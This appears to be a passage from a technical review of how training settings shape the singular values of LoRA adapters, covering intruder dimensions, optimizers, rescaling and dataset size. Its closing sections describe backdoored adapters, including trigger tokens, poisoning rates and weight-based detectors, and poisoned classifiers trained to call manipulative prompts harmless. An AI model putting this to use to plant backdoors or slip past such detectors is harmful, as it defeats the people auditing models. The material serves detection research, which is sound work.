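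### Larger and flatter at the same time

Liu and colleagues found that in supervised fine-tuning, a higher learning rate can make a few directions less dominant in the adapter, whereas the sweeps by Shuttleworth and colleagues and by Xie and Alanwar might suggest that it makes them more dominant. The results are compatible because an intruder appears when a direction is strong enough compared with the base matrix, whatever its share of the adapter.

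Suppose the critical strength of a base matrix is 10. An adapter trained at a low learning rate has singular values of (4, 1, 1, 1), and one trained at a higher rate has (12, 6, 6, 6). The second adapter should produce an intruder because its leading value exceeds the critical strength. Yet its spectrum is flatter, with a top share of 0.40 instead of 0.57 and an effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, of 3.17 instead of 1.84. If the higher rate had raised the other three values to 11, the spectrum would be even flatter and there could be four intruders.

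Flattening helps prevent intruders only if the adapter's overall size stays the same. Xie and Alanwar tested this with artificial updates to about 24 of Qwen's matrices. They put the same Frobenius norm either into a single random direction or evenly into 16 of them. The evenly spread update had to be about three times larger before intruders appeared. At equal norm, each of its directions had a quarter of the single direction's strength, but only one of the 16 had to cross the threshold for an intruder to appear. An adapter that went from one dominant direction to 16 equal ones could therefore still gain intruders if its norm more than tripled.

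The learning rates in the two 2026 sweeps overlap. The share of Mistral's matrices with intruders rose from 3% to 93% as the learning rate increased from 0.00005 to 0.0004. Liu and colleagues, also using mathematics problems, saw effective rank rise in supervised fine-tuning at 0.00005 and 0.0005. Both trends therefore probably occur over a similar range of learning rates, though not necessarily in the same adapters. The base models differ, and Mistral is unusually prone to intruders. The ranks also differ, at 256 and 16, but Mistral still had intruders in 49% of its matrices at rank 8 with a learning rate of 0.0002.

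None of the three papers reports size, shape and direction together across a range of learning rates. The closest comparison, by Shuttleworth and colleagues, varied α instead. At rank 64, their RoBERTa adapters had few or no intruders with α = 128. With α = 8, they had many intruders, a lower effective rank and more forgetting. Accuracy on MNLI was nearly the same, at 87.2% and 86.7%. If both sets of runs followed the main recipe, which keeps the product of α and the learning rate constant, the learning rate was 16 times higher with α = 8.

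In that comparison, the higher learning rate went with both a steeper spectrum and more intruders, so the evidence on the spectrum's shape conflicts. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate with α fixed, while here α fell as the rate rose. With α reduced, the higher rate would mainly let A move further, which could steepen the spectrum through the feedback between A and B. The RoBERTa runs were also very long and trained the model to classify sentences, not to write out solutions. Any of these differences could have reversed the trend.

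## Measurements over the course of training

Training longer increases the summed learning rate, as does raising the learning rate. Comparing checkpoints from a single run shows how the effect on the leading singular values builds up while the base model, data and recipe stay the same.

### One intruder dimension from checkpoint to checkpoint

Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one weight matrix through a LoRA run. At many intermediate steps, they computed the leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix and recorded each vector's singular value and its highest cosine similarity with any base singular vector. The intruder dimension's singular value rose gradually, moving it past the base directions in the ranking, and its direction kept changing.

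The base matrix is frozen, so the rise in the singular value must come from the adapter. The change in direction is harder to interpret, because growth in the adapter's strength alone could cause some of it. In the random-matrix example, increasing that strength from 1.1 to 2 reduces the angle between the leading singular vector and the adapter's direction u from 65° to 30°, even though u stays fixed. Tracking the singular vectors of ΔW at the same checkpoints would show whether the adapter's own direction also changed.

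In the learning-rate sweep on MNLI, forgetting and the number of intruder dimensions kept growing after test accuracy had stopped improving. Both trends appeared within single runs, so differences in learning rate can't explain them, but growth in the adapter's overall size might.

An adapter can keep growing after accuracy levels off because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while the training loss also depends on how confident the model is. Examples that the model already classifies correctly still produce small gradients, which Adam can turn into nearly full-sized steps. Two checkpoints from one run can therefore have the same accuracy but different leading singular values, so matching adapters by accuracy doesn't ensure that they had the same amount of training.

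Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in sequence, merging each task's adapter into the model's weights before starting a new one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated in the merged weights. Comparing only the last adapter with the weights it started from would therefore miss the intruder dimensions from the first five tasks. The LoRA models also lost their earlier skills faster than fully fine-tuned ones, especially at low rank.

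### More data or more steps

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on subsets of MNLI of different sizes. At rank 8, more data produced more intruder dimensions. They describe this growth as linear before it levels off. At rank 1, the number was similar for all subset sizes.

The recipe fixes the maximum number of passes through the data, so a larger dataset also means more steps. Cutting MNLI to a tenth of its size reduces five passes from about 123,000 steps to 12,300, and the summed learning rate at rank 8 from about 9 to 0.9. More varied examples may require changes in more directions, or the extra steps may push more directions past the critical strength. Training on the small subset for 123,000 steps would help distinguish these explanations.

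Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that the number of intruder dimensions stays level at rank 1 because rank-1 adapters have limited expressive power. The rank itself may also cap the number. A rank-1 adapter adds one direction to each weight matrix, so it can introduce about one intruder dimension there, whereas a rank-8 adapter can introduce about eight.

If the summed learning rate determines when directions cross the threshold, the rank-1 adapters would also approach their ceiling sooner, because the main recipe's peak learning rate is eight times higher at rank 1 than at rank 8. On a tenth of the data, the summed learning rate at rank 1 is about 7.4, nearly as high as at rank 8 on the full dataset. Many rank-1 adapters could then have crossed the threshold even on small subsets. This fits an explanation based on steps, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the data.

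### How much of the shape comes from the optimizer

In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) plotted every singular value of the adapter product during training. They trained rank-8 adapters with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry. They trained RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews and Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions.

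Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients, M, and finds its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ. It discards the singular values in S and moves the weights by −η·UVᵀ. If M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the step has three equal singular values of η. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation that maps most of the singular values to between 0.7η and 1.3η. The weights therefore move about equally far in each direction of the step, however weak the gradient in that direction.

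With Muon, the singular values of BA grew almost in parallel, and the effective rank stayed close to 8 in every adapted matrix. With AdamW, the pattern varied by matrix. In the first layer's query matrix, the larger singular values grew faster than the smaller ones, and the effective rank changed during training rather than staying near its maximum.

Muon equalises the steps of A and B separately, so the even growth of their product needs an explanation. Kang and colleagues explain it with a simplified problem in which BA must match a target matrix. (They swap the names of A and B, so the factor that starts at zero is their A.) If A's random starting values are small, the strong directions of the two factors soon line up with each other and with the target. Both factors then grow at a rate of about 1 in each direction, so after time t the corresponding singular value of BA is about t². Each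 singular value grows until it reaches its target, so the weakest direction of the target is matched first.

Plain gradient descent does the reverse, because a direction with a larger target has a larger gradient. The table applies both rules to the targets 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7, which Kang and colleagues used in a synthetic test. The gradient descent figures use the gradient-flow equation from the two-direction example, with every direction starting at 0.01.

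| Leading singular value | Top share, equal-rate growth | Top share, gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 6.25 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 8.00 (finished) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In this idealised problem, equal-rate growth and gradient flow end with the same spectrum, which the task determines, but the spectrum's shape before then depends on the optimizer. Under equal-rate growth, the spectrum starts flat and gets steeper as the weaker directions stop growing. Under gradient flow, it is already steep when the adapter is small, and it flattens only near the end.

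The spectra of the language-model adapters trained with Muon never became steep. Probably either the runs ended before the strong directions could outgrow the weak ones, or noise kept the weak ones growing. It seems unlikely that the tasks required eight equally strong changes. Kang and colleagues warn that equal growth could strengthen directions that the task doesn't need. A flat spectrum from Muon is therefore weak evidence that an adapter learned many different things.

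The comparison does not control for step size. The RoBERTa runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, but the same learning rate does not move the weights equally far under Adam and Muon. For a matrix with 768 rows, an Adam step for B can have a Frobenius norm about 28 times that of a Muon step, unless the implementation rescales Muon's steps, as some do. If A barely moved under Muon, the even growth also has a simpler explanation. The singular values of A₀ are already nearly equal in a standard adapter, so those of BA₀ are nearly proportional to those of B.

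Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of size by equalising the singular values of each Adam step for B while keeping the step's Frobenius norm the same. After supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, accuracy at the best learning rate was 44.4% with equalised steps and 43.0% with ordinary Adam steps for Llama-3.2-3B, and 20.9% and 22.2% respectively for Llama-3.2-1B. If the equalised steps also flattened the trained adapter's spectrum, as Muon's steps did in Kang and colleagues' experiments, adapters with similar accuracy could have quite different spectra just because of the optimizer.

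### Reading a direction from one checkpoint

A singular vector read from one checkpoint may not last until the next. To measure the rotation described earlier, Liu and colleagues collect an adapter's r output-side singular vectors at two steps into matrices U₁ and U₂ and calculate

overlap = (1/r) · ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖_F²

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of vectors span the same space, and 0 if the spaces are at right angles. For two random 16-dimensional spaces in 3,072 dimensions, it would be about 0.005.

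Their simplified model offers an explanation for the faster rotation under GRPO at low learning rates. In the model, features shared by related inputs push successive updates in similar directions, which keeps the adapter's space stable. GRPO subtracts a group average, which removes much of this effect. At higher learning rates, gradient noise causes additional rotation, and it causes more when no average is subtracted. This would explain why the gap between the two training methods narrows as the learning rate rises.

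Liu and colleagues compare later steps with step 5. If every step has the same length, the first five make up only 1% of the movement in a 500-step run, so the overlap with step 5 could be low even if the adapter's directions had settled by step 50. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training would test stability better, but a decaying learning rate makes late steps so small that almost any adapter would look settled.

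The overlap is also a poor measure of change in the leading direction. It counts all r directions equally, so it can drop because weak directions change while the strongest stays the same. It also ignores rotation within the space. If the first and second singular vectors swapped places, the overlap would still be 1, even though the leading vector would point in a completely different direction.

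Such swaps are easiest when singular values are nearly equal. Suppose two directions have singular values of 1 and 0.99, and a small symmetric change mixes them with a strength of 0.01. The singular vectors turn by about 32°. If the values were 1 and 0.5, the same change would turn them by only about 1°. An adapter trained with Muon has similar singular values throughout, so its leading vector may be close to arbitrary, and the space spanned by all the vectors is more meaningful.

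A single checkpoint can show that a direction in the LoRA update ΔW differs from those of the base weights W. Determining whether it has differed since the first few steps would require comparing ΔW with W at several checkpoints.

### Larger batches with fewer steps

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that a shorter training run produced a steeper spectrum, but their experiment also changed the batch size. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems, starting from the base model without supervised fine-tuning.

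Every run made one pass through the same problems, with eight answers per problem, so the total amount of data was fixed. Quadrupling the batch size from 64 to 256 answers reduced the number of steps from 674 to 168. The peak learning rate stayed at 0.00001, so the learning rate summed over all steps also fell by a factor of four, from about 0.0038 to 0.00095.

The table gives the average effective rank of the adapters and their accuracy. Kazakov and Javat call their measure a participation ratio, but its formula is the one for effective rank, applied to squared singular values.

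| Batch size | Steps | Effective rank, r = 8 | Effective rank, r = 64 | Effective rank, r = 256 | Accuracy, r = 8 | Accuracy, r = 64 | Accuracy, r = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 674 | 4.71 | 13.81 | 17.96 | 78.1% | 73.1% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 337 | 4.18 | 10.28 | 13.11 | 64.0% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 168 | 3.98 | 8.86 | 11.26 | 20.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

At all three ranks, the run with the largest batch and fewest steps had the steepest spectrum. From the smallest batch to the largest, effective rank fell by 15% at rank 8, 36% at rank 64 and 37% at rank 256. If more steps make a spectrum steeper, step count alone can't explain this result. It doesn't prove that fewer steps make a spectrum steeper either, because the batch size changed too.

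The effect of batch size may be larger than it appears in the table. In the GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate, including rates just below and above the one used here. If effective rank also fell in the runs in the table, the adapter trained with batches of 64 had a flatter spectrum at step 168 than at step 674. The gap between batch sizes would then be wider at an equal number of steps than at the end of training.

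A larger batch reduces gradient noise by averaging over more answers, and in Liu and colleagues' model, weaker noise leaves the spectrum steeper. With Adam and a fixed amount of data, however, a larger batch also means fewer steps, and the two effects can cancel. If noise dominates each step, quadrupling the batch halves the gradient noise, so each entry drifts about twice as far per step in its favoured direction. With a quarter as many steps, the total drift halves. The random movement also halves, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. The adapter ends up half the size but with roughly the same balance between drift and noise, so something beyond this averaging must have sharpened the spectrum.

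One possible explanation is that the runs had reached different stages of learning. At rank 8, accuracy was still rising when the run with batches of 256 ended. At rank 64, the runs with larger batches never started learning, and a second random seed gave nearly the same accuracies. But the rank-256 adapters failed at every batch size and their effective rank still fell by more than a third, so the difference between successful and failed training can't be the whole explanation.

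Comparing the batch-64 adapter at step 168 with the finished batch-256 adapter would equalise the number of steps, though the learning-rate schedules would also have to match. A second comparison could run the larger batches for 674 steps, which would use more data. Together, the two tests could show whether the sharper spectrum comes from the batch size or from stopping earlier.

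## What happens when the leading directions are rescaled after training

If the size of a leading direction reflects what an adapter learned, changing that size should change how well the model performs its task. Rescaling the direction after training tests this because it changes only the size.

### Shrinking the top intruder

Shuttleworth and colleagues took the highest-ranking intruder dimension in each fine-tuned weight matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ:

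W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σuvᵀ

Here σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value and vectors in the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the intruder, and setting it to 0.7 reduces a σ of 10 to 7. Matrices without an intruder stayed unchanged.

The table shows the resulting percentage changes in test accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused. The MNLI and QQP adapters are for RoBERTa-base, and the mathematics and code adapters are for LLaMA2-7B. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

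| Adapter | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Accuracy, λ = 0.1 | Forgetting, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| MNLI, rank 8 | −0.2% | −14.5% | −1.9% | −23.1% | −5.1% | −24.7% |
| QQP, rank 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% | −3.3% | −52.0% |
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% | – | – |
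| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% | – | – |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% | – | – |

At λ = 0.7, the QQP adapter kept its accuracy and its forgetting fell by a third. The rank-256 mathematics adapter did about as well at λ = 0.3. Much of the intruders' size therefore contributed nothing measurable to these tasks.

The leading directions can still matter. At λ = 0.1, the rank-1 MNLI adapter lost 18.7% of its accuracy, falling from 86.8% to about 71%. The rank-16 mathematics adapter lost 15.0% at λ = 0.3. These losses may occur because low-rank adapters have few other directions, but the rank-16 code adapter lost only 1.6% at λ = 0.3.

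You can't tell from a drop in accuracy which behaviour a direction encodes. On MNLI, the top intruder might help the model judge whether one sentence implies another, or it might only help turn that judgement into the right label. To find out, you would need to compare the model's answers with and without the direction on inputs designed to separate the two. The rescaling experiments described here don't do this, because they measure only task scores, forgetting or the number of intruders.

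Forgetting also starts to fall before accuracy changes. Shrinking the QQP adapter's leading directions by 30% reduced forgetting nearly two thirds as much as shrinking them by 90%, with no loss of accuracy. Almost any oversized update might behave this way. The base model's loss on general text is close to a minimum, so small changes to the weights do little harm and larger ones do disproportionately more, whereas accuracy changes only when the model's highest-scoring answer does.

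Most of the forgetting often remained even when the top intruders were nearly gone. In the rank-1 MNLI adapter, a λ of 0.1 removed only 13.3% of the forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that some matrices have no intruder and others can have several, although a rank-1 adapter can introduce only about one per matrix. They also note that an intruder is not exactly perpendicular to the base directions, so removing it does not restore the base matrix. In the random-matrix example, an adapter direction of strength 2 creates an intruder with singular value 2.5, so removing the intruder removes more than the adapter added.

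As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues rescaled a neighbouring singular vector that came from the base model and had a similar singular value. Shrinking it increased forgetting sharply and lowered accuracy more than shrinking the intruder did. Enlarging the intruder by 50% increased forgetting but left accuracy roughly unchanged.

The control shows that shrinking a strong direction doesn't always reduce forgetting. It doesn't show that intruders differ from the adapter's other changes in this respect, because the neighbouring vector belongs to the base model, whose training had already tuned that vector's size. A better comparison would shrink the whole adapter, or a part of it that produced no intruder.

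### Shrinking or flattening the whole adapter

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* while testing LoRA-Norm. LoRA-Norm keeps an adapter's singular vectors, makes its singular values more equal and then rescales them to keep their sum the same. They tested it on 18 rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on code, mathematics or instruction following.

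Flattening a spectrum in this way also shrinks the adapter's update. If the singular values (4, 1, 1, 1) become (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75), their sum is still 7, but the leading value falls by more than half and the Frobenius norm falls from 4.36 to 3.5. Any benefit could therefore come from the flatter spectrum or from the smaller update.

To separate the two, Tian and colleagues also multiplied all of a matrix's adapter singular values by one constant, which changes the size but not the shape. They chose the constant to match either the flattened adapter's Frobenius norm or its output energy. The output energy is the average squared length of the adapter's output on real inputs:

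output energy = γ² Σ si²qi

where si is a singular value of BA and qi is the average squared component of the inputs along the corresponding direction. A large singular value adds little output energy if the inputs rarely point its way.

The table gives average scores on the task each adapter was trained for and on other abilities. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, the scores on those other abilities fall below the base model's.

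| Version | Own task | Other abilities | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 66.5% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Adapter as trained | 68.0% | 69.6% | 2.7 |
| Flattened by LoRA-Norm | 72.1% | 72.8% | 0.3 |
| Shrunk to the same Frobenius norm | 70.6% | 71.6% | 1.1 |
| Shrunk to the same output energy | 72.7% | 72.5% | 0.5 |
| All values equal, same output energy | 72.3% | 72.6% | 0.4 |

Shrinking to the same output energy worked about as well as flattening. Its average task score was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance, and its shortfall was 0.18 points larger (95% interval 0.04 to 0.35). Flattening scored 1.3 points higher than shrinking on the task for the Qwen mathematics adapters but 3.3 points lower for the Llama code adapters. Each group had only three adapters, so these differences are weak evidence that shape has an effect of its own.

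Shrinking the adapters reduced their typical output to about 29% of its original size, but raised their scores on their own tasks by 4.7 points. Training had therefore made these adapters much stronger than they needed to be. This may happen more easily when the base model is already good at the task, as it was here. The original adapters had improved on it by only 1.5 points on average.

Shrinking also helped adapters that had trained only lightly. The Qwen code adapters trained for about 1,560 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00002, for a summed learning rate of only about 0.016. Shrinking them raised their score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 64.2% to 76.6%. An adapter can evidently be too strong for its own task even after light training, so excess size alone does not indicate a high learning rate or a long run.

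### Changing the relative sizes

An earlier paper, *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changed the ratios between an adapter's singular values while keeping their sum and the singular directions fixed. It edited the adapters for two kinds of weight matrix, the attention output and the last layer of each feed-forward block, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with a separate adapter for each of four tasks.

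One version of the edit randomly raised some singular values and lowered others. In all eight combinations of model and task, the score stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the original. The exact ratios between the singular values therefore seem to matter little, at least for changes of this size.

Other changes to the ratios lowered Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Tian and colleagues used gradients from 128 calibration examples to estimate how strongly each direction affected the loss. When they used the same multipliers as in the random version but boosted the most sensitive directions, the score fell from 59.0% to 53.5%. When they set each multiplier from the sign and size of the gradient, it fell to 17.3%, and to 1.7% if the sum was free to change. The same method, however, raised Llama's score on CommonsenseQA from 74.0% to 78.4%.

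Training therefore assigns sizes that are neither optimal nor arbitrary. It is unclear how much the choice of directions contributed to the collapse to 17.3%, because the random edit matched the size of the milder gradient-guided edit, not the one that caused the collapse.

### Enlarging adapters above and below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also scaled up finished adapters by a series of factors and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. For a rank-256 Llama adapter, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained scale, 13.7 at twice that scale and 15,562 at four times. A rank-16 OLMo-2 adapter, whose directions were far below their critical strengths, had a perplexity of only 7.5 at four times its trained scale.

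Across 16 adapters, the rescaling factor at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times the base model's value was typically 1.4 times the median factor at which intruders appeared. The two factors had a rank correlation of 0.86. Perplexity on the adapter's own task worsened only at much higher factors. Some of the correlation follows from how the factors are measured. Doubling an adapter's size before the test would halve both factors, so both would vary with size even if intruders had nothing to do with forgetting.

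Xie and Alanwar tried to remove this effect of size with a test that matched norms. They divided an adapter's matrices into those predicted to be above the critical strength and those predicted to be below it, then enlarged one group at a time, with the same total Frobenius norm in each case. On Mistral, which had a base perplexity of 4.9, enlarging the group above the critical strength raised perplexity to 9,340, while enlarging the group below it raised perplexity to 39.

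This 240-fold difference is less informative than it looks. With the adapter at twice its trained size, 221 of Mistral's 224 matrices were above the threshold, leaving only three in the other group. Enlarging the first group was almost the same as enlarging the whole adapter, which gave a perplexity of 9,092. If the matrices have similar norms, each of the three would have had to change almost nine times as much as a typical matrix in the larger group. The two groups therefore also differ in the number of matrices changed and the size of the change to each. Perplexity is also the exponential of the loss, and the loss rose only about 3.6 times as much for the first group as for the second.

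The comparison is more balanced in Qwen, where 143 matrices are above the threshold and 53 are below it at four times the trained size. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio for Llama was about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar consider these ratios conservative, because matching the norms pushed some matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds. But equal Frobenius norms don't guarantee equal effects on a model's outputs. In the LoRA-Norm experiments, adapters with matched norms typically differed almost threefold in output energy. The threshold may identify the more harmful changes, but its measured advantage outside Mistral is modest.

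### Five synthetic updates of equal size

Strength, concentration and direction vary together in trained adapters, so Xie and Alanwar built five artificial updates to Qwen's matrices, including the two random ones compared earlier. They gave each update a Frobenius norm of twice the matrix's critical strength, θ̄. A concentrated update put its whole norm into one direction, and a spread-out update divided it among several. They then multiplied each update by a range of factors and looked for intruders.

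| Update | Where it points | Result as it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Random direction | An intruder in every matrix, typically at a factor of 0.5 |
| Spread over 16 directions | Random directions | Intruders at about three times that factor |
| Concentrated | Along the base matrix's top directions | No intruders at any strength |
| Spread out | Along the base matrix's top directions | No intruders at any strength |
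| Concentrated | Along a weaker base direction | A new leading direction at about 0.5, but no intruder |

The first result matches the theory exactly, since half of 2θ̄ is θ̄. The second shows how much later intruders appear when the same norm is spread out.

An update can change which direction leads without introducing a new one. Suppose a base matrix has a largest singular value of 10 and a middling one of 2. Adding 12 along the middling direction raises its value to 14, which makes it the leading direction of the new matrix. It is not an intruder, because it points exactly where it did in the base matrix. Harder training could likewise produce a large leading singular value, and even change which direction leads, by strengthening a direction the base model already had.

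These synthetic tests show when intruders appear but don't measure how much harm each update does. A strong update along the base matrix's top directions creates no intruder but could still damage the model.

### Capping the strength before training

If excess strength causes forgetting, limiting it in advance should help. Xie and Alanwar cap α separately for each weight matrix, aiming to keep the final leading singular value at or below 0.7θ̄, where θ̄ is the matrix's critical strength. Suppose the usual α would lead to a final value of 12. If the critical strength is 10, the limit is 7, so the rule cuts α to 7/12 of its usual value. At a critical strength of 20, the limit is 14 and α stays the same. Calculating the caps requires the singular values of the base matrices and one constant from an earlier training run.

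Unlike the other interventions, the cap applies throughout training, so the adapter can adjust its directions to the lower α. On Mistral, it cut the rise in Wikipedia perplexity by 62% and improved task perplexity from 1.427 to 1.333. Lowering α also recovered about half of the HellaSwag accuracy that the uncapped adapter had lost, and accuracy on grade-school math problems was at least as good as before.

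Reducing α uniformly or halving the learning rate worked about as well as capping each matrix separately. Perplexity was 16% better with the separate caps than with the uniform reduction, but the accuracy tests showed no clear difference. The separate caps therefore seem to add little beyond a guide to how large the overall reduction should be.

Raising the strength had the opposite effect. With a target of 1.3θ̄ instead of 0.7θ̄, forgetting was 30% worse. The cap made almost no difference to Qwen's adapter, which was already well below its thresholds. When Xie and Alanwar instead raised α to bring Qwen's weaker matrices closer to their thresholds, Wikipedia perplexity rose by 0.99 instead of 0.35.

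## Comparing finished adapters whose training differed

The rescaling experiments mostly used adapters whose training the researchers had controlled. An adapter from a public hub usually comes with much less information about its training. Interpreting its singular values requires comparing them with those of other adapters, which may have been trained with a different learning rate, number of steps, rank or dataset.

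The training recipe can affect an adapter's intruder thresholds far more than the task does. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, changes in rank (from 8 to 256) and peak learning rate together moved the thresholds by more than a factor of ten. Adapters trained on four different tasks, all for the same base model, had overlapping thresholds. However, thresholds vary so much between the matrices of one adapter that this overlap could hide a task effect of a few per cent.

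Their formula could work on public adapters with unknown training recipes because it uses the adapter's leading singular value regardless of why that value is large. Inferring what an adapter learned requires knowing why.

### Dataset size

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of one to six images and kept every other setting the same. Smaller sets produced adapters with larger Frobenius norms and larger singular values, and the difference was clearest in the leading singular values. The researchers suggest that the model overfits small sets faster.

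The relationship is strong enough to estimate the number of training images from a finished adapter. For each layer, the paper's method finds the reference adapter with the closest singular values, then takes a vote across layers to estimate the number of images. The table compares its accuracy with that of a version that uses only Frobenius norms.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct, from singular values | Correct, from Frobenius norms |
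|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 85.3% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.5% |

Guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. The norms alone do nearly as well as the full list of singular values, so most of the usable information is in the adapter's overall size.

Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the opposite trend with text, but in their runs a larger dataset also meant more steps. The settings that Salama and colleagues held constant presumably include the number of steps, in which case a smaller dataset meant more repetitions of each image. Repeated images produce similar gradients, which should make Adam's steps point in the same direction more often and the adapter grow faster. More data can therefore make an adapter larger if the number of passes over the data is fixed, or smaller if the number of steps is fixed.

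### A backdoor detector without a published recipe

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried to detect backdoors in a benchmark of 500 rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The 400 clean adapters were trained on eight datasets of instructions and reasoning problems, including GSM8K and HumanEval. The other 100 had a backdoor, triggered by a rare token in half of them and by a specific phrase or pattern in the rest. The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

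They added up the adapter products for the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computed five statistics from the sum: σ1, the Frobenius norm, the top share, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. In a held-out test, a classifier combining them correctly identified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. Kurtosis and top share, neither of which changes when the whole adapter is multiplied by a constant, received about 80% of the weight.

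One example in that version contains an error. It describes a poisoned adapter with a σ1 of 8.5 and a top share of 0.92, so the singular values must sum to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, but the example gives it as 12.3. Anyone reproducing the detector would need the raw singular values to tell which figure is wrong.

The revised version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, keeps the four attention matrices separate, which gives 20 features per adapter. The new detector made no errors on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Single features did much worse, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65 for σ1 and 0.75 to 0.83 for the top share, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

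Neither the main text nor the appendices give the learning rate, the number of steps or the size of the training sets, or identify which datasets contained the poison, so it is unclear whether the clean and poisoned adapters were trained in the same way. Training length could differ greatly. HumanEval has 164 problems, while SQuADv2, another of the clean datasets, has about 130,000 training questions, so one pass through SQuADv2 takes nearly 800 times as many steps. If training length varied that much among the clean adapters but was similar for all the poisoned ones, a classifier could partly learn to recognise training length.

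Testing on held-out adapters doesn't solve this problem, because those adapters presumably come from the same training runs or ones like them. Perfect accuracy shows that the two groups differ consistently, but not why. Using the top share instead of σ1 removes the effect of a simple change in scale, but training can also change the spectrum's shape. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the direction of that change varied with the learning rate.

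The result of another test in the revised paper is harder to attribute to the recipe. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the 20 tokens that the leading singular direction of Llama's attention output matrix promoted most strongly. They then checked this list for the word that the backdoor makes the model output, a variant of "HACK", and recorded its rank as 21 if no such token appeared.

Clean adapters had an average rank of 21, so the word never appeared. In poisoned adapters, the average rank was 20.35 when 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. A higher learning rate could strengthen this direction, but it wouldn't by itself make it favour a particular word that clean training data doesn't teach. The word's rank is therefore better evidence of what the adapter learned than σ1 or top share. However, the test covers only one matrix and requires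 knowing the backdoor's output in advance.

The base model also has a large effect on these statistics. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues analysed 2,104 adapters by averaging the five statistics over all of each adapter's matrices, standardising them and comparing the results by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model family and −0.154 between adapters for different families. The adapter's layer matters too. On a combined measure, from 0 to 1, of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79.

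### Clean and poisoned adapters with the same recipe

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters with the same settings. Each adapter trained for 200 steps in batches of 16, with a rank of 16, an α of 16 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The adapters trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to label prompts as either harmless or attempts to manipulate a language model. The clean adapters trained on 546 prompts. For the poisoned adapters, Lelle added 15 to 24 manipulative prompts that began with a trigger phrase and were labeled "harmless".

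Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of its number of entries to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The standard deviation of these norms across the matrices was higher in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. If the poison made no difference, the probability that the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values would be about 1 in 46,000. Chance remains an unlikely explanation even though Lelle tested 19 features.

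The content of the training data can therefore affect an adapter's singular values even when the recipe stays the same. The small difference in dataset size probably doesn't explain the result. Every run had 200 steps, so the poisoned runs repeated each example about 5.6 to 5.7 times and the clean runs about 5.9 times. If the trend for images also applies here, fewer repetitions would make the poisoned adapters slightly smaller, not larger.

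But the effect was small. On average, norms in the poisoned adapters were 2% to 3% higher for the feed-forward matrices and 0.4% to 1.4% higher for the attention matrices. If an adapter's norms are proportional to the learning rate, raising the rate from 0.0002 to 0.000206 would also increase them by 3%, and few people would consider that a different training recipe.

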